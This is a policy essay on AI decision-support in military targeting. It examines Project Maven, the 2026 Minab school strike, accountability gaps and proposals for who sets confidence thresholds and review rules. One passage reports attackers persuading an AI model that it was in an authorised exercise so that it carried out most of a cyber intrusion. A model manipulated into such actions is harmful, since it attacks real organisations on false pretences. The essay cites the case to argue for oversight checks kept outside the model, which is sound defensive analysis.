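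Someone also chose to try out the models in Somalia. According to Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, the first generation detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes with less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson writes that mistakes carried lower operational risks there. Presumably the risks were lower for the programme but not for Somali civilians, who had no say in the choice.

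Shabibi describes a strike during the 2019 raid in Syria that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat a vehicle near the raid as a threat. The commander was responsible for that judgement under whatever rule covered the raid.

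### How the Minab school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Erfan (2026) gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so explanations of the strike rest mainly on unnamed officials and commercially available satellite images.

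The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Erfan writes that by 2017 new walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. American databases still listed the site as military.

An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the database the US military uses to develop its targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its database entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for it and for its automated replacement, MARS, which is years late. In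 2020, Congress's auditors criticised long-standing deficiencies.

The preliminary American inquiry found that Central Command officers had generated the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to TRT World, citing The New York Times. Other procedures could have caught the error. Military lawyers examine the target list, and Albergotti's sources said that reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images if something seems odd, but a reviewer who sees only an old image has little reason to suspect a problem.

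Commanders had also received a more general warning. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, senior officers received messages warning that the intelligence behind the Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The officers added the targets to the strike list anyway. Two of the sources told Cohen that the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

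Under American doctrine, target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target, is optional. It is unclear whether anyone began vetting for the Minab strike. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that no command has an excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism.

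Erfan, citing Bloomberg's investigation, writes that the Pentagon under Pete Hegseth had cut the staff working to reduce civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

Old entries are dangerous in a large campaign because small yearly changes add up. The images behind the Minab entry were seven years old, according to The New York Times. If 1 in 100 listed buildings changed use each year, a list of 1,000 seven-year-old entries would contain about 68 errors. Few of those buildings would be schools, but planners could not know which ones without checking.

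The obvious safeguard would have been a mandatory limit on data age. According to the accounts so far, the databases produced a warning, but commanders could proceed despite it. Several institutions set the conditions for this, and the company that built the software was not one of them. The doctrine made vetting optional, the Defense Intelligence Agency maintained the database, Hegseth cut the staff and Central Command set the pace.

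### What part AI played

Early reports suggested that people, rather than AI, were to blame. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the error was probably human, according to the report as republished in Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the people who compile target lists.

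In September, however, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the inquiry considered overreliance on AI one of the contributing causes. According to Erfan, who writes a partisan newsletter, Maven let staff build and check target lists in minutes instead of hours, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Erfan writes in his headline that the Pentagon "blames AI", but his article lists AI as one failure among several.

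These accounts are consistent if AI led people to wrongly believe the target was being checked, but did not create the false target itself. The officials in March were asking whether a model had picked out the school. The September findings concern checks that people skipped, partly because they thought Maven was doing them.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". That may be a fair reading of its contract, but if some of the staff believed the opposite, nobody had clearly assigned the check on data age, and each side could assume that the other was doing it. This is the integrator's problem that Müller and colleagues describe. A written list of what Maven did not check would have been an easy remedy.

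The role of Claude, the Anthropic model then connected to Maven, is less certain. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not directly create targets. The Times account is more plausible for Minab because the site was already on a list.

Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided this error because it can take in far more information than human-led systems. The information was available, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But software would have prevented the strike only if someone had run it on recent data for every target, and if commanders had heeded its warning instead of bypassing it, as they reportedly did with others.

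### How the law applies to Minab

According to Erfan, the United Nations has found that the strike probably meets the legal definition of a war crime. Separating the United States' obligations as a state from the actions of individuals helps in assessing that finding.

If the reporting is accurate, the case against the state is strong, because planners have a duty to verify targets and a legal presumption protects schools. The United States chose the day the war began, and the target was a fixed building that could have been struck a week later. It was therefore feasible to buy a recent satellite image or consult the 2019 note, even if that was not feasible in the final hours. It does not matter for the state's responsibility whether the fault lay with the Defense Intelligence Agency, Central Command or a lawyer, because all of them acted for the United States.

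The government's best defence would be that the commanders acted reasonably on information from the agency responsible for it. That defence works for an officer who saw only an entry with no warning, but it is weak for anyone who read that the data needed re-vetting and went ahead to save time.

Convicting an individual of a war crime would be harder. The officers apparently believed they were attacking a naval base, which would normally rule out an intentional attack on civilians. A prosecutor could argue that ignoring the warnings met the recklessness standard from the Galić case. But the reported warnings were about the age of the target intelligence in general. To prove recklessness about the school, the prosecutor would need to show that a particular officer knew of a serious risk of killing civilians and accepted it. If no subordinate committed a crime, their superiors would not be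 liable either.

The International Criminal Court is also an unlikely venue, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. An American court-martial could consider dereliction of duty, but the armed forces would have to bring the case against their own officers.

### The unpublished inquiry

Within a week of the strike, American analysts had completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which showed that the United States was responsible. The third stage is normally a Defense Intelligence Agency review of all relevant images and intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this review by early July, and that his sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

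Officials disagree about why. One told Cohen that a more independent inquiry, led by a general from outside Central Command, had replaced the stage. His other sources said that both could have happened at the same time, and that senior leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when the agency's third-stage review of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted the president's claims and the agency's director later lost his job. If the second explanation is right, officials avoided the review most likely to show which rule had failed.

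The outside general, whom the Pentagon had not named, submitted findings in April. Central Command, whose officers had reportedly bypassed the warnings, then held on to the findings. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed more examination. Central Command also restricted access to the interviews with those involved, although officers still choosing targets in Iran might have learned from them. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

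Congress has learned little more. In March, more than 120 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth asking about AI's role and whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a war crime. Some two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings in the summer. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards for civilians.

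Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This was apparently the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The Minab strike supports the witnesses' point, since by every account people approved it.

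Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced in July, that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This rule might not have prevented the Minab strike. By most accounts the target did not come from AI, so the rule might not have applied. Even if it had, an officer could have checked the target against the old database, a non-AI source that listed the school as a military site. The bill would also need to require that the source be recent and independent.

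### What changed in Maven afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises a September Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff get more open-source information about civilian activity near targets. Central Command has also tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

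The three bodies had to act together because each controlled a different part of the rule. Palantir could write software to spot an inconsistency but could not order officers to act on it. Central Command could order a fresh review of each target but depended on others to display the newer information. The Maven office could make the result part of a system that other commands use. The reported participants do not include legal reviewers, although a function that helps classify buildings as military or civilian bears directly on a legal judgement.

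The reports do not say how strong an inconsistency must be before Maven flags it, or who may clear the flag. Those are new decision-validity rules, and they matter as much as the software. If 2% of 13,000 planned targets were wrong, and Maven flagged 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones, staff would receive about 1,500 flags. Only about 230 of those would mark wrong targets, and another 26 wrong targets would go unflagged. Over 38 days, that is about 40 flags a day, each needing someone with the time to investigate and the authority to hold up a strike. A command with one civilian-harm specialist would struggle to keep up, and its officers might start to clear flags as readily as they reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings.

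The Pentagon's central office for responsible AI is also short of staff. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that Congress's auditors found the office had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, the month of the strike.

Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school that an old entry lists as a barracks, an officer can take the school off that day's strike list, but the entry does not change. A planner who works from the database without Maven could nominate the school again. To prevent that, the Defense Intelligence Agency would have to receive the flag, check it and change the record. Letting Maven change records by itself would be risky, because a mistaken correction could hide a real barracks or turn a clinic into a target for every user at once. But without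 automatic correction, someone at the agency needs to be responsible for acting on each flag by a deadline. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the Minab site had changed, but seven years later the correction had still not reached the database.

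## Proposals for dividing the authority to set the rules

The changes to Maven after Minab needed three bodies to cooperate, but that doesn't settle who should decide when they disagree about a setting. Procurers, developers, commanders and legal reviewers all have a serious claim to that authority.

### Four claims to the last word

A ministry that buys a system can impose one requirement on every supplier and every unit, and can refuse a product that fails it. Oktenli's commentary for the Modern War Institute relies on this power when it calls for a control layer that a programme office can require and a test range can exercise. But programme officials work far from the strike, often years before it, and can't know how many vehicles in a province are launchers. A minimum score that suits one theatre may therefore be badly wrong in the next. Officials could instead require an adjustable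 threshold, a log of every change and a display of each picture's age, and leave the choice of score to someone closer to the strike. This answers the objection well, but it gives up much of their claim to be the principal rule-setter.

Developers know more than anyone else about how a model fails. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck, when fog is making it classify every vehicle as a truck or the enemy has set out cardboard wheels to fool it. But even developers know such errors mainly as rates, and Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point out that it is hard to predict from a system's statistical accuracy what it will do in a particular case. A company also has a commercial reason to make its product look fast and productive, and no public mandate to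 decide how much risk civilians should bear. One way to use the company's knowledge safely would be to let it declare scores meaningless in certain conditions, such as fog, but not let it decide that a score of 0.94 is enough to justify a strike.

The commander's claim to this authority fits how many Western armed forces say they work. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, describe mission command, in which leaders state their intent, set the risk threshold, define the outcome they want, and trust subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Choosing the score at which a staff may act seems to be part of setting the risk threshold. Commanders also know the operation and are accountable for it.

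On the other hand, they see little of the model and are often short of time. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time limits set by the situation, as when a nuclear missile may land within 30 minutes, from those superiors create by pressing staff to keep up with the machine. The paper treats the reported use of AI targeting in Gaza as a case of such pressure. A commander can prepare for the first kind of limit by writing the rule beforehand, but pressure from above is harder to deal with because the commander who would write the rule may also be applying the pressure.

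A commentary in Responsible Statecraft argues that algorithmic targeting, by design, prevents the commanders who authorise a decision and the lawyers who assess it from knowing its basis. If that were always true, neither group could write a sensible rule. The claim is too strong for image classifiers, because an officer can look at the picture. It is more plausible for a score that combines intercepted signals with months of someone's movements, but even then a commander or lawyer can insist on evidence that did not pass through the model.

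Lawyers have an advantage because nobody should be judging them by the number of strikes, but their job covers only part of the decision. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that, in British targeting doctrine, the legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or lose the cooperation of a local community. If 0.90 and 0.95 are both lawful minimums, choosing between them is a question for the policy side.

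Most operational lawyers also only advise. A state could let them veto thresholds they consider unlawfully low, which would use their independence without asking them to weigh the risk of missing a launcher against the risk of striking a lorry. But the veto's effect would depend on how strictly the lawyers interpreted the law. Israeli military lawyers, whose findings bind the army, reportedly approved its casualty limits in Gaza.

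### Outer limits from ministers and legislatures

An officer who acts once on a calibrated score of 0.95 takes a 5% risk of a mistake, while whoever sets 0.95 as the minimum for a campaign accepts about 50 mistakes in every 1,000 strikes made at that minimum. Amoroso and colleagues argue that an armed force which knows its system errs in about 10% of cases accepts that it is virtually certain to hit people it is not allowed to attack, and therefore breaks the rules on distinction and proportionality. This legal argument seems too broad, because it would also condemn any long campaign, where some mistakes are virtually certain however careful the staff. But it is a good reason to have elected politicians set the outer limits, since they answer to the public for the campaign as a whole.

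Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a binding treaty but, given the poor relations between the major military powers, would accept national doctrine and military manuals. Before allied governments fully integrate AI decision-support systems, Summers wants them to agree which judgements should stay human.

Legislators are poorly suited to setting the score threshold for acting on launcher detections in a particular province, and statutes take too long to change when the enemy adopts a new decoy. Legislators can more usefully impose limits that apply in every theatre, such as a duty to keep records or a maximum age for the intelligence behind a planned strike on a building.

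### The Cove's matrix and unit procedures

The Cove proposes that Australia publish a matrix of standards. The matrix would cover five phases of targeting, from surveillance to the assessment of effects, at three tempos: deliberate, dynamic and time-sensitive. It would also distinguish three roles for AI: decision support, recommendation, and recommendation with execution. Each of the 45 cells would become a line of doctrine, but The Cove doesn't propose what to put in them.

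The boundaries between cells would matter as much as their contents. At 0247 the target is on a "dynamic" list, but the ninety-second window suggests it is "time-sensitive". If the standard for time-sensitive targets were laxer, a headquarters could qualify for it just by passing on a recommendation late.

The Cove also drafts five procedures that units could adapt while they wait for the doctrine.

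1. **Call-and-response.** The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and a flag showing where the data came from. The commander acknowledges each one before authorising the strike.
2. **Bias flag.** Staff tag a target if the training data are of unknown origin, if an ally provided them, or if someone has recently updated the model. The tag does not stop the strike, but it changes the paperwork and the trigger for a later review.
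3. **Second pair of eyes.** Another officer must also approve a strike if the expected civilian harm passes a set level or the recommendation comes from an ally. The unit sets a maximum delay.
4. **Legal script.** The legal officer asks whether evidence independent of the AI shows a lawful target, whether the proportionality assessment holds, where the data came from, and whether Australian rules of engagement allow the strike whatever the ally's standard. The last question is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
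5. **After-action review.** Each strike leaves a record of the model, the score, the checks and any flags. Higher headquarters combine these records and use them to revise doctrine.

The legal script's question about independent evidence is probably the most valuable part, because the answer helps even if the score is worthless. But the legal officer at 0247 has only thirty seconds, or six per question, so most of the answers would have to be ready before the recommendation arrived. The bias flag could also lose its effect in a coalition, because a unit that uses only an ally's tool might flag everything.

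A bigger gap is that none of the five procedures sets a minimum score. The operator would announce 0.94 and the commander would acknowledge it, but neither would know whether it was high enough to act on. The after-action records could eventually help answer that by showing how often outputs with that score were right. As drafted, though, they cover strikes but not refusals, so headquarters would learn little from recommendations that commanders rejected.

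### An authority check outside the model

Oktenli would build the commander's authority into the system as a condition for acting. The check sits outside the AI, at the point of action. Before a high-stakes action, the system must hold for a limited time and abort if authorisation does not arrive. The required level of authority depends on what the action could harm. A system might collect more sensor data by itself, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's explicit approval. The operator sees only four possible outcomes: act, hand the decision to a person, hold, or abort.

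The check is kept separate from the model because people can talk a model out of its own restraint. Oktenli cites a cyberattack, disclosed by an AI developer in November 2025, in which state-linked attackers persuaded a model that it was taking part in an authorised exercise. The model then carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations. Attackers who deceive a model this way still cannot supply an officer's authorisation to a separate mechanism.

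Oktenli intends the check for autonomous systems, but it could also suit software like Maven, which transmits fire orders. Because the check treats the AI as a black box, an armed force could in principle add it to a tool whose workings the force cannot inspect.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a more elaborate version. A planner writes an ordinary operation order and pairs its paragraphs with rules that software can execute, and a legal officer reviews them. Each delegation down the chain of command can only narrow the authority it passes on. For certain types of engagement, several designated officers must approve, each through a separately administered system, so that one compromised component cannot authorise force. The worked example is a search-and-rescue drone in a fictional exercise, a very different setting from a wartime targeting cell.

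Aborting by default can itself cause deaths, so a commander or minister, not the engineer who builds the timer, should set the rule for what happens when no answer comes. The check also confirms only that the right person approved. Officers with the necessary authority approved the Minab strike, so the mechanism would have allowed it unless somebody had added a condition on the age of the data.

### Directives written before the operation

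Devitt proposes that commanders think through their decisions carefully before an operation and sign them as an "advance control directive". The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

The commander prepares the directive with legal advisers, simulation experts, decision scientists, technologists and people with operational experience. In simulation, they slow down fast operations so that the commander can work through each decision, and speed up slow ones that would otherwise be too dull to follow. The directive then states what the system may do and under what conditions. Devitt suggests that higher-ranking commanders should understand each directive under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for the system's deployment.

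Devitt lists nine kinds of content, including the terrain and weather the system can handle, the missions it may perform, the commander's risk preferences and the records it must keep. One item separates functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised. After a mistake, investigators could use this distinction to see whether the product had failed or had done what the commander allowed.

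Devitt wrote about autonomous weapons, but a directive for a targeting tool might let staff act on a launcher identification in open country by day if it scores at least 0.95, the picture is less than three minutes old, and an independent sensor confirms it. If any condition fails, staff would have to call a named officer.

The best reason to doubt this approach also comes from medicine. Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in ways nobody discussed. Devitt replies that designers can limit what a machine does, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. But the enemy and nearby civilians are not party to that agreement and can still change the situation. Decision support has an advantage here because the officer on duty can notice when the situation no longer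 resembles the one in the directive. Giving the directive an expiry date would also help.

Devitt compares commanders to patients, whose consent is not valid if they receive misleading information. By this reasoning, a commander who signs a directive without seeing the model's error rates has not validly authorised the threshold in it. If armed forces adopted this as a rule, commanders would have a strong reason to refuse to sign until the programme office or the company produced the test results.

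### Minimum decision times

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. In its example, which resembles the Australian one, a naval officer sees a 94% confidence score for a hostile attack craft and has time to read the number but not to ask what could account for the other 6%.

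The proposal draws on studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds cannot build even minimal awareness of the situation, and their understanding improves noticeably until about seven seconds. Research suggests that combat identification becomes significantly less effective when position updates are delayed by about ten seconds. Commanders could extend the five-second period or waive it for operational need, and the law would exempt systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells.

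Drivers only have to make sense of the road in front of them, whereas the Australian commander had to judge sixteen hours of other people's intelligence work. A five-second minimum would also stop very little. One Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target, which would meet the requirement, and an officer who took only the minimum could approve 720 strikes an hour. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that five seconds might not have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, when the operator had less than ten seconds.

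A minimum review time that varied with the target would do more than a fixed one. For a building that has stood in the same place for years, waiting at least a day would usually do little to hinder the attack. Amoroso and colleagues want designers to slow systems down at high-stakes decisions, but they also warn that in nuclear early warning, checking an AI's output may use up all the time the AI saved. A ministry that buys a tool for its speed should therefore measure the time from detection to a checked decision.

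### Life-cycle frameworks

Life-cycle frameworks spread duties among everyone who handles a system, from its first specification to its retirement. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the AutoPractices Project, uses nine stages, including procurement, testing, training, tactical use and a final review. It drew on 49 participants from technical, military, legal and political fields. Its main advice is to set limits on a system's use early, keep people at different stages in contact, and train all of them continuously.

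*Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, by Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, argues for spelling out principles such as human agency in practical terms. It defines human agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do in its context, to decide on suitable actions in time, and to act in a way that can affect the system's use. The commander at 0247 could affect the system's use by refusing the recommendation, but had little understanding of the system.

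Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) argues that accountability, legal compliance and civilian protection apply at every stage. The meaning of a confidence threshold, for example, depends on the training images, the test set, how the integrator displays the score and the number of launchers in the province, so no office can get it right at one stage and then stop reviewing it. Assaad and Dorsey likewise call for a layered process across the whole life cycle, because failures of military systems can be catastrophic.

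These frameworks are useful for identifying people whom a narrower process would leave out, but less useful for settling disputes. The AutoPractices toolkit leaves governments to work out how to implement its practices. If testers want a minimum of 0.97 and the commander wants 0.90, the government still has to decide whose minimum applies.

### What each design would have changed at 0247

The table applies the designs to the Australian scenario. Some entries are inferences, because Oktenli and Devitt wrote about autonomous systems.

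| Design | Who sets the minimum score | Who can demand more that night | Who can accept less | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in the scenario | Probably the ally or its supplier | The commander, by refusing | Unclear | The commander's memory and whatever the ally's tool logs |
| The Cove's matrix and procedures | Doctrine, if someone fills in the cell | The commander, or the second officer by withholding approval | Whoever the doctrine names | Model, score, checks and flags |
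| Authority check outside the model | Whoever writes the conditions | The commander, by withholding authorisation | Someone with the power to change the conditions | Who authorised the strike, and under which conditions |
| Advance control directive | The commander who signs it, with expert advice | The officer on duty | The signatory or a superior | The signed directive and a log of events |
| Five-second minimum | Nobody, since it covers only time | The commander, who can also take longer | No limit on the score; a commander with waiver power can shorten the time | Presumably the times of recommendation and approval |
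| Life-cycle duties | Several offices, unless the state names one | Depends on national procedure | Depends on national procedure | Documents from each stage, if the state requires them |

A directive with a minimum of 0.95 would have had the largest effect on what happened that night. The commander would have had to refuse the strike or call a named superior, instead of improvising a question to the ally's intelligence staff. Refusing would have meant forgoing a strike that went well. The Cove's procedures would have led to a better conversation but possibly the same decision, and the five-second rule would have changed nothing.

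The directive also brings the most knowledge to a single decision, because lawyers, technologists and commanders examine the system together before anyone signs off on it. That knowledge becomes outdated, but a life-cycle framework can keep it current if people at different stages actually talk to each other.

A statutory minimum has the most democratic legitimacy but is the hardest to correct. A directive is easy to revise between operations, but it reflects one commander's view of acceptable risk unless superiors or ministers have set its bounds. An external authority check may be the quickest to change, which is useful after a mistake. The danger is that someone under pressure could loosen a condition for every unit in an afternoon.

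A signed directive is hard to improve on for showing who is answerable for a rule. The authority check identifies who approved a strike but not necessarily who wrote the conditions, so it would need a separate record of changes to them. The Cove's after-action reviews would reveal more than the other designs about whether a rule works, but only if headquarters also collected the refusals.

### Free to tighten, approval to loosen

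Several of these proposals make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. Commanders may lengthen a five-second minimum at will but need waiver authority to shorten it, and in *Law at the Speed of AI* a delegation can narrow authority but never widen it. Under rules of engagement, too, subordinate commanders can usually add restrictions but not remove those a superior has imposed.

The main reason to require approval for loosening the rules but not for tightening them is that commanders can come under pressure to loosen them. In Gaza, according to Israeli officers, the army attacked people with lower ratings when it ran short of targets. A commander who must ask a superior before lowering a threshold has to give a reason, and a shortage of targets would be hard to defend in writing. Tightening is often urgent. An officer who realises that the model is mistaking ambulances for troop carriers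 should not have to wait for permission to stop trusting it.

Tightening a rule can also harm people, however. Of 100 vehicles with calibrated scores of 0.92, 92 are launchers. Raising the minimum score from 0.90 to 0.95 spares the eight other vehicles but leaves the 92 launchers free to fire, at least until someone looks again. A commander might also replace the blocked strikes with artillery fire over a wider area, which could be worse for civilians. For some settings, neither direction is obviously safer. A shorter limit on the age of data makes staff look again, but it may also rush them into striking before the limit expires.

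Commanders should be free to tighten a rule at once, but should have to report the change and the reason for it. A superior could then lift a standing restriction that was doing more harm than good. The superior could not lawfully order a commander to approve an unlawful attack, so the commander would keep the power to refuse a particular strike.

Approval to loosen a rule is hard to get in ninety seconds. If the minimum score at 0247 had been 0.95, the commander would have needed a superior who was awake, informed and able to think quickly, and that superior might have approved the request without examining it. It would be better to settle foreseeable exceptions beforehand, for example by allowing a lower score when a launcher is visibly preparing to fire. Approval for any other exception should lapse after the operation, so that the exception does not become the normal threshold.

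### When an ally built the tool

The Australian commander could have refused the recommendation but could not have changed the ally's threshold. Australia could add its own minimum score, but that would give little protection if the ally's scores were poorly calibrated. To choose a meaningful minimum, Australia would need the ally's test results, which the ally might keep secret.

Without those results, an Australian rule would have to rest on things Australians can check. It could require a recent picture, evidence from outside the tool and an Australian officer's authorisation. An external check like Oktenli's could enforce these conditions without access to the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that allies record each state's restrictions in a shared agreement, which software on both sides would apply. The ally would also have to promise to announce changes to the model. The Cove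 uses the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic to show how abruptly a supplier can change, and an Australian rule based on one model's mistakes might not suit its replacement.

A stricter Australian rule could also just change who approves a strike. If the Australian commander refuses, an allied officer may approve it under a looser standard. Australia would have followed its own law, but the people near the target would be no safer. This is the best reason for Summers's proposal that allies agree on the important limits in advance, even though they might agree on weaker limits than the most cautious ally wants.

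### Whether shared authority leaves nobody answerable

All of these designs involve more than one office, so one objection is that nobody will answer for a rule to which everyone contributed. Inside Story asks who is responsible if the soldier who fires has neither the information nor the agency to challenge a target that AI selected. Responsibility might move up the chain of command, but it is unclear to whom. Filler compares AI with long-range artillery and strategic bombing, which also distance those who use force from those who suffer it, and holds that institutions themselves create any gap in accountability.

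Amoroso and colleagues want states to define explicitly who is responsible for what at the design, deployment and operational stages. For a threshold, a state could make one official responsible for the test results, another for the estimate of how common launchers are and a third for the minimum score. Someone must also be responsible for the whole threshold, because it can fail even when each part is reasonable, for example if nobody applies the intelligence staff's estimate to the testers' error rates.

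Australia already has a position that could take on this job. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Australian defence policy requires every function that uses AI to have a known Accountable Officer, who answers for the function's actions and their results. That officer also chooses how people will control the system, and the armed forces must document each delegation and each transfer of accountability.

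The Accountable Officer would need the power to demand test results, suspend the tool and change the threshold. An officer without those powers would be there mainly to take the blame. If the tool was borrowed from an ally, the officer could not change its software but could forbid Australians to act on its recommendations until the ally explained the score. Under this arrangement, if the strike at 0247 had killed a family, investigators could have asked the officer why Australians were relying on a number they could not interpret, and asked the commander why the answer to one improvised question had been enough.
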